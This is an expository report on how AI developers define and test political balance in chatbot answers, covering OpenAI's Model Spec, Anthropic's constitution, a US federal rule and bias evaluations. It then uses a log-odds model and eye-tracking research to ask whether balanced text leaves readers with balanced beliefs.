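# Balanced AI answers and what readers take from them

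## What AI developers ask for when they ask for balance

AI developers usually want their systems to give balanced answers to contested questions, such as whether a government should tax the wealthy more. A balanced answer describes the main positions fairly and leaves the conclusion to the person who asked. Developers have stated this aim in public documents, and they train their systems towards it and publish test results for it. The US government requires a form of neutrality in the AI it buys. These efforts all concern the text of the answer. Psychologists and communication researchers, many of them working before chatbots existed, have studied how people respond to two-sided material. Readers may notice, remember or believe one side more than the other, so fair text can still leave them with a lopsided view. How often this happens is an empirical question.

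### Language models and specs

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text in almost any voice. They then train it on conversations so that it responds as an assistant answering a user. Developers shape its conduct mostly at this later stage. They have to choose, because the same underlying model could learn to argue for one party, refuse political questions, or set out several positions.

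A spec is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. The October 2026 version is the eighth since May 2024, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

To train a model towards a spec, developers can write example answers that follow the rules and have the model imitate them. They can also have people or other models grade its attempts against the rules, and reinforce the attempts that score well. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model the text of written rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's Model Spec does not prescribe any of these methods. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the document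 an interface and not an implementation, written mainly for people to read and debate. The Spec usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what OpenAI's models do now. Training can also lag behind a revision, teach something unintended, or miss rare situations, so the text of a spec is weak evidence of how a model answers.

That gap is one reason for testing. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had begun collecting difficult prompts for each principle in the Spec, using models to generate them and human experts to review them. By March 2026 it had released a fuller suite, Model Spec Evals, which is meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of scenarios. The company describes the suite as part of a wider set of tests, which includes separate ones for truthfulness and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to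 hear.

### OpenAI's rules on balance

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out its balance rules under the heading "Seek the truth together". The first rule is that the model must never try to steer a user in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, refusing to discuss controversial topics, and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Because the rule covers emphasis as well as omission, an answer could mention every position and still break it, for instance by developing one at length and mentioning the others only briefly.

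OpenAI also tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, though what this requires depends on the question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on the evidence and emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support. For a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally provide context, including laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly say are wrong.

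When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those backed by reliable sources. It should give all positions their "strongest arguments" and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". A view that few people hold should still get its best case, but it should not take up half the answer.

OpenAI asks for proportionate treatment rather than equal space. When nearly all the evidence points one way, an answer split evenly between two positions would break the rule by giving them equal standing despite very unequal evidence, which critics of journalism call false balance. The same section also says that where there is no moral ambiguity and no valid opposing view, the model should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". In its example, a user asks whether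 tall people should be allowed to play sports. The right answer is yes, and replying that the question is complex and has many perspectives counts as a violation.

The rule measures proportion by both acceptance and evidence, but doesn't rank them. The two often agree, though a popular belief can be poorly supported, and a well-supported one can be known only to a few specialists. The rule also doesn't specify whether acceptance means acceptance by the public or by experts. In disputes about values, evidence can settle only part of the question. The model has to use judgement in all these cases, and so does anyone checking its work.

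Such rules describe a property we can call "output balance", where each significant side gets a fair share of the text's space, strength and care. Space is the easiest to measure. Strength is the quality of the arguments, and care includes neutral wording and even-handed use of qualifications.

### The taxes answer

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a model answer to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The answer takes no side. It opens with the case for an increase. Higher taxes can raise revenue for services such as healthcare and education, governments can use the money to improve lives, especially for people on lower incomes, and some proponents think it fair that people who can afford more should pay more. A second paragraph gives the case against. Higher taxes could discourage investment, slow growth and weaken the incentive to innovate, and wealthy people and corporations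 may move their money to countries that tax them less. The answer closes with one sentence on trade-offs, which describes setting tax rates as a matter of "balancing revenue goals, economic impact, and societal values".

The case for takes up 54 words, the case against 64 and the closing sentence 17. This is close to an even split, which is easy to defend on a question that divides both voters and economists. The order and wording are less balanced. The case for comes first, and the answer states most of it directly, using "can", and attributes only the fairness argument to "some proponents". The case against uses "may" and "could", and presents the damage to investment and growth as something opponents suggest. However, the case against is longer and describes a more specific chain of events, from higher taxes to tax havens to capital flight.

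The answer gives no figure, study or source for either side, so a reader cannot tell how much revenue such taxes tend to raise or how often the rich leave. The near-equal split meets the duty of proportion only if the two cases deserve roughly equal weight, which the reader cannot check from the answer. OpenAI's note on the example credits the answer only with acknowledging the benefits while presenting economic counterarguments.

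OpenAI also gives an example of an unacceptable answer, to the question of whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. It calls adoption the better choice and lists ethical, environmental and social reasons. The acceptable answer describes advantages and drawbacks of both options and matches each to a different kind of owner. A reader can see this difference in the text without knowing anything about the person who asked.

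### Who can switch balance off

Objectivity is a default that people who use the model can change. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override instructions at the "root" and "system" levels. Developers who build products on the model can override those at the "developer" level and below, and users can override those at the "user" level and below. Even hints from context can override instructions at the lowest level, "guideline". For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

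OpenAI's rule on objectivity sits at user level, so only an explicit instruction can override it. If a user asks for an essay arguing that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should write it, but it should not adjust its answers to a user's presumed politics without being asked. OpenAI explains that trust rests on defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from them visible.

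OpenAI generally lets developers instruct the model to argue one side, though it concedes that users may not know about the instruction. In one example in its 2025 text, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks the model what it believes, and the model argues against the policy. OpenAI is stricter about its own consumer products. It has committed never to use hidden system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, and it does not let third-party customisation there introduce biases or omissions that could impair users' ability to form informed opinions.

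### The revision of October 2026

The wording quoted above and the taxes answer come from the October 2025 version. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Seek the truth together" is no longer a main heading, and 日本時事新聞 lists "Be honest and transparent" in its place in the outline.

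*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity among its stronger defaults. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, and the model still should not assume they want one because it guesses that would please them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) agrees on both points. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that compares the old and new texts, finds them similar overall in philosophy and practice. It is more critical of the new examples, many of which have answers too obvious to guide a model through a hard case.

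### Anthropic's constitution and the federal rule

Mowshowitz also contrasts the two leading specs, saying that OpenAI writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character. Their guidance on political questions is much the same. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and generally keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people will not welcome it.

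Anthropic goes further than OpenAI's "strongest arguments" in one respect: Claude should be able to make the case for a position it does not hold in terms that people who hold it would recognise and endorse. This makes human judgement part of the definition of a good answer, but the people judging are assessing the account of their own side. A committed supporter of a wealth tax can confirm that the case for it is fairly put, which doesn't show what an undecided reader took from the answer.

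The US government asks for balance in the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy on factual questions and candour about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools, and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain from vendors both documentation and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

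The federal rule is looser than either spec about what a balanced answer contains. It does not require proportionate attention, and much of it depends on what the developer intended. A model whose training unintentionally made its answers lean one way could fall short of OpenAI's standard without clearly violating the rule's ban on intentional bias.

### How developers measure balance

Anthropic published its main test, which it calls Paired Prompts, in November 2025. Researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair set the same task from opposite political sides, for example essays in favour of two parties' competing health policies. Another language model then read the tested model's two responses together and graded them on three criteria. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests got equally serious help, with similar depth and quality of argument. The second,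 opposing perspectives, is whether a response acknowledges the other side through counterarguments or caveats. The third, refusals, is whether the model declined the task.

In that round Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. All of these models have since had successors. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 46% of responses, and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can be even-handed without acknowledging opposing perspectives because the grader compares both essays in a pair. If the model writes equally forceful one-sided essays for two people, it is even-handed between them, but each person sees only one essay, which is not balanced.

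OpenAI's test, from October 2025, comes closer to the situation in the taxes example. Its researchers wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with the wording of each question ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grading model scored each response from 0 to 1 on five axes of bias:

| Axis | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | The response dismisses or belittles the user's viewpoint |
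| User escalation | The response takes up and amplifies the user's political slant |
| Personal political expression | The model presents political opinions as its own |
| Asymmetric coverage | The response stresses one legitimate perspective and neglects others, though the user did not ask for one side |
| Political refusals | The model declines a political question without good reason |

Asymmetric coverage is the axis closest to output balance and to the ban on selective emphasis. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any sign of political bias. Emotionally charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and asymmetric coverage was one of the most common forms of bias.

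Neither test scores proportion in the full sense of the Spec, which would require an independent estimate of how widely accepted and well supported each position is. Both tests use a language model to grade the complete text against a list of criteria, so they don't measure what human readers take from it. Readers may skim, already have an opinion about taxes, or forget the second paragraph by the next day. Outside researchers have asked ordinary users to rate how fair such answers seem, but those ratings don't measure what the users learned.

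The reasons OpenAI gives for its rules concern people's autonomy and their ability to form informed opinions, but the tests measure only the text. A developer may have good reason to stop there, since trying to manage users' beliefs could itself be steering. Still, the taxes answer would probably pass on all five of OpenAI's axes, and it would get the same grade whether the person who asked read to the end or stopped after the arguments in favor.

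## A simple model of how balanced text becomes belief

The taxes answer gets the same grade whether a reader finishes it or stops halfway, but those two readers may form different opinions. A short formula can show how large the difference might be, and at which step between the page and the reader's belief a fair text can become lopsided. The formula is an illustration with round numbers, though psychologists have tested similar formulas.

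### Log odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim gives it odds of 3 to 1. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, because the odds are 1 to 1. At 70% the log odds are about +0.85, and at 30% they are about −0.85. The scale has no ends, so complete certainty lies infinitely far out in either direction.

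The scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief, the new log odds equal the old log odds plus the "weight of evidence". That weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) sets out this form of the rule, drawing on the statistician I. J. Good. *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) shows that a further piece of evidence adds its own weight to the total.

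A piece of evidence with a weight of +0.5 raises a 50% belief to 62%, but a 90% belief only to 94%. Both steps are the same size in log odds, so researchers can use that scale to compare subjects with different starting points. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses log odds to measure how far evidence moves language models' forecasts, because a model's final probability depends partly on its starting probability.

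For a question that isn't simply true or false, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the probability stands for how confident the reader is that the policy is right.

### From argument to belief

The model adds up what each argument contributes:

new log odds = old log odds + the sum over all arguments of (a × c × w × e)

- e is the strength the argument deserves, positive if it supports the claim and negative if it opposes it.
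- a is the share of the argument that the reader reads.
- c is the share of that part that the reader understands and retains.
- w is the weight the reader gives it, where 1 is the weight it deserves and 0.5 is half of that.

If a, c and w are all 1, the reader's belief moves by the sum of the e terms. If a reader gets through 80% of an argument, retains half of that and gives it half the weight it deserves, the argument has a fifth of its full effect.

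On an evenly matched question, output balance means that the e terms sum to zero. The reader's shift is then zero only if a, c and w are the same for both sides, unless differences happen to cancel. Small differences compound because the formula multiplies them. Suppose each side's case has a total strength of 1, and an undecided reader loses 10% of the case against at each of the three steps. Only 73% of that case remains, and the reader moves from 50% to 57%.

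Dividing persuasion into steps is an old idea. Chaiken (1980) noted that much persuasion research assumed that messages change opinions through reception (attention and comprehension) or through yielding. Reception corresponds to a and c, and yielding to w. More recently, *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) simulated both how people select evidence and how that evidence then changes their beliefs.

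The published model closest to this formula is in Rollwage and Fleming (2021), *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*. They simulated decision-makers who receive one noisy piece of information, choose between two options, and then receive another piece. An unbiased decision-maker adds the log odds of the two pieces. A biased one first multiplies the log odds of the later piece by 1 + b if it agrees with the initial choice and by 1 − b if it disagrees, where b runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (contrary information is ignored). This multiplier corresponds to w. In the simulations, strong bias cut the share of correct final decisions from 85% to about 77%.

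*Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* also describes a model with separate weights for confirming and disconfirming evidence, and considers an alternative in which people grow more confident in whatever they chose, regardless of how strong the new evidence is. The formula here has no term for that effect, so it would not account for a reader who becomes surer of a view just by being reminded of it.

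People depart from the simple sum even on questions that have nothing to do with politics. In five online experiments reported in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026), participants saw six red or blue squares at a time. Each square was one source's prediction of the correct colour, labelled with the probability that the source was right. A source that is right 65% of the time should get a weight of 0.62, and one that is right 55% of the time should get 0.20. A source at 50% should get no weight, since it is no better than a coin toss. Participants chose the colour favoured by the sum in 69% to 84% of trials, depending on the experiment, and the 50% sources influenced their choices. They were told how reliable each source was, whereas someone reading a chatbot's case for and against a tax has to guess how much each argument is worth.

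The formula adds the arguments as if they were independent, but arguments in real answers often overlap. The taxes answer includes the arguments that higher taxes could discourage investment and that they could slow growth. Lower investment is one reason growth would slow, so the sum counts part of the growth argument twice. The formula also assumes that reading half an argument conveys half its strength, which is false if the skipped half contained the main reason. Finally, it takes e as given, though people who disagree about taxes often disagree about e.

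### Three worked cases

If an answer gives two arguments for a claim, each worth +0.5, and two against it, each worth −0.5, its e terms sum to zero, so the answer has output balance.

In this model, an undecided reader starts with 50% belief in a claim, then reads all of the case for it and 60% of the case against it. The reader understands everything they read and weighs it fairly. The case for the claim adds 1.0 to the log odds and the case against subtracts 0.6, which leaves +0.4, or a belief of 60%. The text favors the case for the claim only through its position. The 60% reading share is an assumption, and eye-tracking studies show how people actually divide their attention.

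Now suppose two readers read and understand everything but start at 70% and 30%. Each gives opposing arguments half the weight they deserve. The reader at 70% starts with log odds of +0.85, adds 1.0 for the arguments they agree with and subtracts 0.5 for the others, ending at +1.35, or 79%. By the same calculation, the other reader ends at 21%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 59, while their average stays at 50%.

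*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) defines a "confirmatory reading" of mixed evidence as one that raises a person's confidence in a claim after two conflicting signals, and both readers fit that definition. The size of the effect depends on the form the bias takes. In Rollwage and Fleming's version, a bias of 0.5 also increases the weight of arguments the reader agrees with by half, and the reader who starts at 70% would end at 86%. Readers can also have rational grounds to give one side less weight, so a widening gap does not prove that either reader reasoned badly.

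The last reader ignores the answer, so every a is zero and the belief doesn't change. A reader who studies all four arguments and weighs them equally doesn't change their belief either. A survey of opinions before and after would show the same result for both, although only the second reader has learned what the dispute is about. Success therefore can't be defined as no change in belief.

A large change is no better as a definition. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, a version of Qwen3 responded most to evidence but also had the worst Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts.

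### Individual tilt and average tilt

Individual tilt is the shift in one reader's log odds caused by a difference in a, c or w between the sides. Average tilt is the mean of these shifts across readers. The readers who started at 70% and 30% have individual tilts of +0.5 and −0.5, so their average tilt is zero. If everyone sees the case for a claim first and loses interest at the same point, every reader has an individual tilt of +0.4, and the average tilt is also +0.4.

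A developer could remove that average tilt by randomising the order of the sides. Half of the undecided readers would then end at 60% and the other half at 40%, for an average of 50%. Each would still have moved ten points in a random direction, for a reason unrelated to the merits. Randomising may be worth doing for a system with very many users, because a fixed order pushes them all the same way. It does not help readers who discount the other side, because their tilt depends on what they already think and not on the order.

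The cancellation is exact only in log odds. Readers who start at 70% would end at 78% or 61%, depending on the order they saw, and the average of those two figures is slightly more than 69%.

*The Communication*, a chapter in an anthology on communication theory, describes a wartime experiment in which researchers gave soldiers either a one-sided or a two-sided programme about how long the war with Japan would last. Both programmes changed opinions a great deal. Neither was more effective for the audience as a whole, but their net effects differed depending on what listeners had believed at the start.

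Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, analysed a more recent experiment that did randomise the order. Each of 1,078 people in Germany read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity, such as coal or offshore wind. They rated their attitude on a nine-point scale before and after. Most found the arguments on their own side more persuasive, but some attitudes hardened while others softened. Such changes can cancel out in the average.

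Banisch and Shamon explain the softening by novelty. In their model, a person's attitude is the number of favourable arguments the person accepts minus the number of unfavourable ones. Committed supporters already accept most of the favourable arguments, so most of what is new to them in a balanced text comes from the other side. Bias pulls the opposite way, because people adopt agreeable arguments more readily. With four possible arguments on each side, the expected change is

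expected change = 2 tanh(βo / 2) − o / 2

where o is the initial attitude, from −4 to +4, β is the strength of the bias, and tanh is a function that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Someone two points from neutral would move a full point towards the middle with no bias, and about a quarter of a point towards it at a β of 0.4. At 0.8 the same person would move a third of a point towards the extreme.

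Balanced text switches from moderating opinion to hardening it at a β of 0.5, close to the value that best fits the data as a whole. The best-fitting values for gas and biomass were clearly below 0.5, and those for coal, wind and solar power were slightly above it. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, so these values may not hold for the German public. Still, they suggest that the same balanced format can moderate opinion on one topic and harden it on another.

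The log-odds formula doesn't account for whether arguments are new to the reader, so it can predict a change in the wrong direction. Suppose the reader at 70% already knew both supporting arguments. Those arguments have already shaped the reader's opinion, so only the two opposing ones count as new. Even at half weight, they lower the reader's belief to 59%, whereas the formula predicted a rise to 79%. The reader's bias is the same in both calculations, but a researcher who saw only the change in belief might call the reader open-minded if it fell and stubborn if it rose.

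### Five senses of balanced uptake

Uptake is what a reader attends to, understands, remembers and comes to believe. "Balanced uptake" could mean at least five things:

- Equal attention: the reader reads the same share of each side's case.
- Equal understanding: the reader understands and retains the same share of what they read from each side.
- Equal weighting: the reader gives each side's arguments the same proportion of the weight they deserve.
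- No net shift: the reader's belief is the same after reading as before.
- Beliefs that fit the evidence: the reader ends with the belief that all the available evidence supports, whatever they believed at the start.

Approval is also a separate matter. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that an answer with a balanced presentation could still please one side more than the other.

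Each of the five can hold while another fails. The readers below all see the same answer, which contains four arguments. The evidence as a whole is evenly balanced, so the belief that fits it is 50%.

| What the reader does | Belief before and after | Equal attention | Equal understanding | Equal weighting | No net shift | Fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only 60% of the case against | 50% → 60% | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
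| Retains only half of the case against | 50% → 62% | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the case against half weight | 70% → 79% | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Treats both sides equally throughout | 90% → 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads only half of the case for | 62% → 50% | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes errors that cancel | 50% → 50% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The reader in the bottom row reads the whole case for the claim, retains half of it and gives that half 80% of the weight it deserves. The same reader reads 80% of the case against, retains all of that and gives it half the weight it deserves. Each case ends up with 40% of its full strength, so the reader's belief stays at 50% even though the reader treats the two sides differently at every step.

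The reader at 90%, by contrast, has read a fair text fairly but is still far too confident about a question that the evidence leaves open. An evenly balanced answer can't correct this error because its two sides cancel out. To bring this reader to 50%, the answer would have to lean against the claim by about 2.2 in log odds, and for a reader who started at 10%, it would have to lean toward the claim by the same amount. When the evidence favors one side, a good answer should move even an undecided reader, so "no net shift" would count against it.

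In Canada's 1988 election, voters on both sides received the campaign's messages to a similar degree but differed in which ones they accepted. The campaign centred on a free trade agreement with the United States, and news coverage was strikingly balanced. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) used interviews with 3,609 voters to test the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people first receive a message and then accept or reject it. About half of the voters could say where the parties and their leaders stood on closer ties with the United States. This knowledge depended on how closely they followed politics (65% of the most aware third knew, against 30% of the least aware third), not on which side they leaned towards. Among those who knew, opinion on the agreement depended strongly on that leaning.

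The example is limited because knowing where a party stands is a much weaker test than understanding its arguments. The measure of leaning also included the voter's own view of closer ties with the United States, which is close to the opinion the measure was meant to predict, but Dobrzynska and Blais got similar results when they used party loyalty alone. They found little support for another part of Zaller's theory, that leanings matter most among the politically aware.

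## What readers look at in an answer

The share of each argument that a reader reads, a in the formula, has so far been an assumption. Researchers can estimate it better by recording where people look. A reader might give one side less attention because it comes later in the answer or because they disagree with it.

### What an eye-tracker records

An eye-tracker is a camera system that estimates, many times a second, where on a page a person is looking. Readers' eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain in *OASST-ETC Dataset* that readers take in visual information only during fixations. Fridman, Ubel and Higgins (2018), in *Eye-tracking evidence shows that non-fit messaging impacts attention, attitudes and choice*, put the average fixation in English at about a fifth to a quarter of a second.

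Researchers use this record to measure dwell time, the total time the eyes spend on a region such as a paragraph, often given as a share of all reading time. They also count how often a reader goes back to a region after leaving it. A backward jump to earlier words is called a regression. Longer fixations are a sign of effort, since people pause longer on rare or misspelled words.

All these measures depend on the eyes staying on a word for as long as the mind is working on it, an assumption that *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes as widely held. Even if it holds, looking time doesn't show what kind of work the mind is doing. Someone who lingers on the argument that a wealth tax drives money abroad may find it convincing, may not understand it, or may be looking for the flaw in it. Someone who already knows the argument may need only a glance. Gaze data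 can therefore rule out that a paragraph changed a reader's mind, if they never looked at it, but a long look doesn't show that it did.

### Position and length in AI answers

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked and where they moved the mouse while reading chatbot answers. The participants were 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker picked topics they wanted to know more about from a list of Wikipedia page titles, calibrated a webcam as an eye-tracker, and asked at least three questions on each topic. In 641 tasks, workers scored one answer at a time, and in another 695 they chose between two models' answers shown side by side.

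On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. In the right-hand answer they concentrated on the opening words, and in the left-hand one on the end of the first line and the start of the lines below it, nearer the top middle of the box. They also read the left-hand answer faster. With only one answer on the screen, they finished early and had time to reread it.

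Length made a large difference to how people read. They reached the end of a short answer quickly and then reread parts of it. In longer answers they spent more of their time near the beginning and progressed more slowly. Part of this difference comes from Chang and colleagues measuring progress as a fraction of the whole text, since anyone reading at a steady speed covers a smaller fraction of a longer text in the same time. Whatever the cause, if a two-sided answer puts the case against a policy last, a reader who runs out of time or patience will give that case less attention.

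Individual readers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer. An average can hide these differences. If half of all readers finish an answer and the other half read only a fifth of the second case, the average share of the second case read is 60%, as in the worked example. But the readers who finish have no tilt, and an undecided reader who stops after a fifth of the second case ends at 69% instead of 60%.

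The study probably understates how much people skip. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and they knew they would have to rate the answers. The researchers also removed 24 workers after quality checks based partly on how much of the text each person had looked at. Webcams are less precise than laboratory equipment, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. But in medium and long answers, where people had to scroll, their mouse movements followed their gaze closely, which suggests the gaze data for those answers are more than noise.

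People were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it, but they may have kept reading because they liked it, or come to like it because they kept reading. The workers' questions were about general, encyclopedia-style topics. Nobody showed them the cases for and against something in both orders, so the experiment measured a preference for early text rather than for whichever side comes first.

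Lopez-Cardona and colleagues provide a partial laboratory check on the webcam study. They used dedicated eye-tracking equipment to record 24 people as they read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. Each participant judged 30 prompts and could skip those they felt unqualified to assess. Reading patterns differed between chosen and rejected responses, which agrees with the webcam study's finding that gaze is related to preference. The design is much less informative about position, because the researchers excluded very long responses to suit their display and showed the two responses one after the other, which removes any effect of a side-by-side layout. For AI answers, the finding about early text rests mainly on the webcam data.

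### Choosing between items

Most research on attention and prior opinion concerns selective exposure, the tendency to choose messages that agree with one's existing views. Participants typically choose between separate items, such as articles or posters. Someone who asks a chatbot about taxes and gets a balanced answer receives both sides together, but can still skip a paragraph, so the research is indirectly relevant.

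People looked longer at election posters from the party they favoured in *Selective Exposure in the Context of Political Advertising* (Marquart, Matthes and Rapp, 2016). The researchers showed 57 people in Austria six pairs of posters for ten seconds each. Each pair had one poster from the left-wing Green Party and one from the right-wing Freedom Party, in random positions. For each step to the left on the researchers' scale of party sympathy, people looked about 0.2 seconds longer at the Green poster and about 0.16 seconds less at the Freedom Party poster. That works out to about 1.7 more seconds on the Green poster for the most left-wing participants than for the most right-wing. Which side of the screen a poster was on made no difference.

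People can tell at once which side a party poster is on from its logo and a familiar face, but they have to read some of the argument in a neutrally worded paragraph before they know whether they agree with it. The study also had few right-wing participants, and Marquart and colleagues declined to conclude that people avoided the other party's posters. People can look longer at their own side's material without avoiding the other side's, and only avoidance would leave an opposing argument unread.

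*Selective Exposure to Information on the Internet* (Zillich and Guenther, 2021) tested the hypothesis that an article that clashes with a reader's attitude causes discomfort, which leads the reader to seek out agreeable material. In the study, 98 students in the German city of Jena read an article on either the benefits or the risks of self-driving cars. They then had up to five minutes to look for information on the web while an eye-tracker recorded what they viewed. Coders classed each search term, search result, article and statement as positive, negative or neutral about the technology. Neither the clash nor the discomfort predicted what students looked at on any of these levels.

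This null result is limited because about three quarters of the articles and 79% of the statements that students viewed were neutral, so they had little one-sided material to prefer. In an answer like the one on taxes, nearly every sentence belongs to one side or the other. The clashing article also produced no measurable discomfort, and Zillich and Guenther suspect that the students did not feel strongly about self-driving cars.

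*Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, by Tian, Zhou and colleagues, directly controlled the mix of opinions in imitation feeds styled after Weibo, a Chinese social network. The feeds covered everyday disputes, such as whether young people may slack off at work. Each contained ten posts, and readers could see a post's title and first two lines before deciding whether to open the full text. The analysis covers 99 students. While skimming the unopened posts, they gave equal attention to those they agreed and disagreed with, and a difference appeared only in which posts they opened. The numbers of posts below are calculated from the percentages.

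| Mix of posts in the feed | Agreeing posts opened | Opposing posts opened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 agreeing, 2 opposing | 44% (about 3.5 posts) | 56% (about 1.1 posts) |
| 5 agreeing, 5 opposing | 49% (about 2.5 posts) | 48% (about 2.4 posts) |
| 2 agreeing, 8 opposing | 62% (about 1.2 posts) | 40% (about 3.2 posts) |

Readers were more likely to open a given post if its side was in the minority, whether or not they agreed with it, but they still opened about three times as many posts from the larger side. When the posts were evenly split, which is the closest match to a balanced answer, agreement did not affect which ones readers opened. Agreement also did not affect how long they spent on a post after opening it. Tian and colleagues link the results to the value that Chinese culture places on moderation, but they did not test that motive or study a group from another country. They also used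 mild topics, and they point out that studies of party politics, where people care more, tend to find a preference for one's own side.

Skill in arguing may also affect what readers look at. In *The role of university students' informal reasoning ability and disposition* (2017), 64 students freely read eight webpages about building nuclear power plants, four for and four against. Students who could already construct a good counterargument tended to look more at the pages opposing their view. Among the rest, those who spent more time on opposing pages either improved at counterargument or moved towards a neutral attitude. But the students chose how to spend their time, so those who looked at the other side may have been more open to it from the start. The first result is still evidence against a simple rule that people look at what they like. People skilled in arguing may study the opposing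 case closely so that they can answer it.

### Attention within one text

A single AI answer resembles a page that presents both sides, and far fewer studies have used such a page. Fridman and colleagues showed 196 students a screen listing three advantages and three disadvantages of vaccination. They recruited students because they expected most of them to favour vaccines. The average length of fixations did not differ significantly between the advantages and the disadvantages, but the students rated the advantages as clearly more convincing, with a mean of 3.82 against 2.94. In the formula, a difference in w can therefore arise without any obvious difference in how carefully people read. However, average fixation length measures only how long each pause lasts, so a student could pause equally long on the words of both lists but read more words of one.

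The experiment mainly tested wording. Before reading, students wrote about times when they had either achieved gains or avoided losses, which put them in a frame of mind focused on one or the other. The list then described vaccination in terms that matched or clashed with that frame of mind. Clashing terms slightly lengthened students' fixations on both the advantages and the disadvantages, and softened their positive attitudes more than matching terms did. Phrasing can apparently make people read both sides a little more closely, without drawing them towards either.

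The study that most closely matches a two-sided answer found that readers looked more at the side they agreed with. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026) asked 57 students at a Chinese college whether genetically modified foods are safe. The students then read a page with a short introduction above two panels of nearly equal length, one supporting the foods and one opposing them. They spent 35.7% of their viewing time on the panel they agreed with and 29.3% on the other. They also returned to the panel they agreed with more often, about 47 times compared with 37. Reading took 109 seconds on average, so the difference in viewing time was about seven seconds.

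The supporting panel was always on the left, so its position could have affected how long students looked at it. As a group, the 22 students who thought the foods safe looked longer at the supporting panel, and the other 35 looked longer at the opposing one. With the two groups weighted equally, the left panel received 32.1% of viewing time and the right panel 32.9%. Being on the left therefore had little effect, unless a difference between the two texts cancelled it. Because the panels were side by side, the experiment did not test what happens when one side appears below the other.

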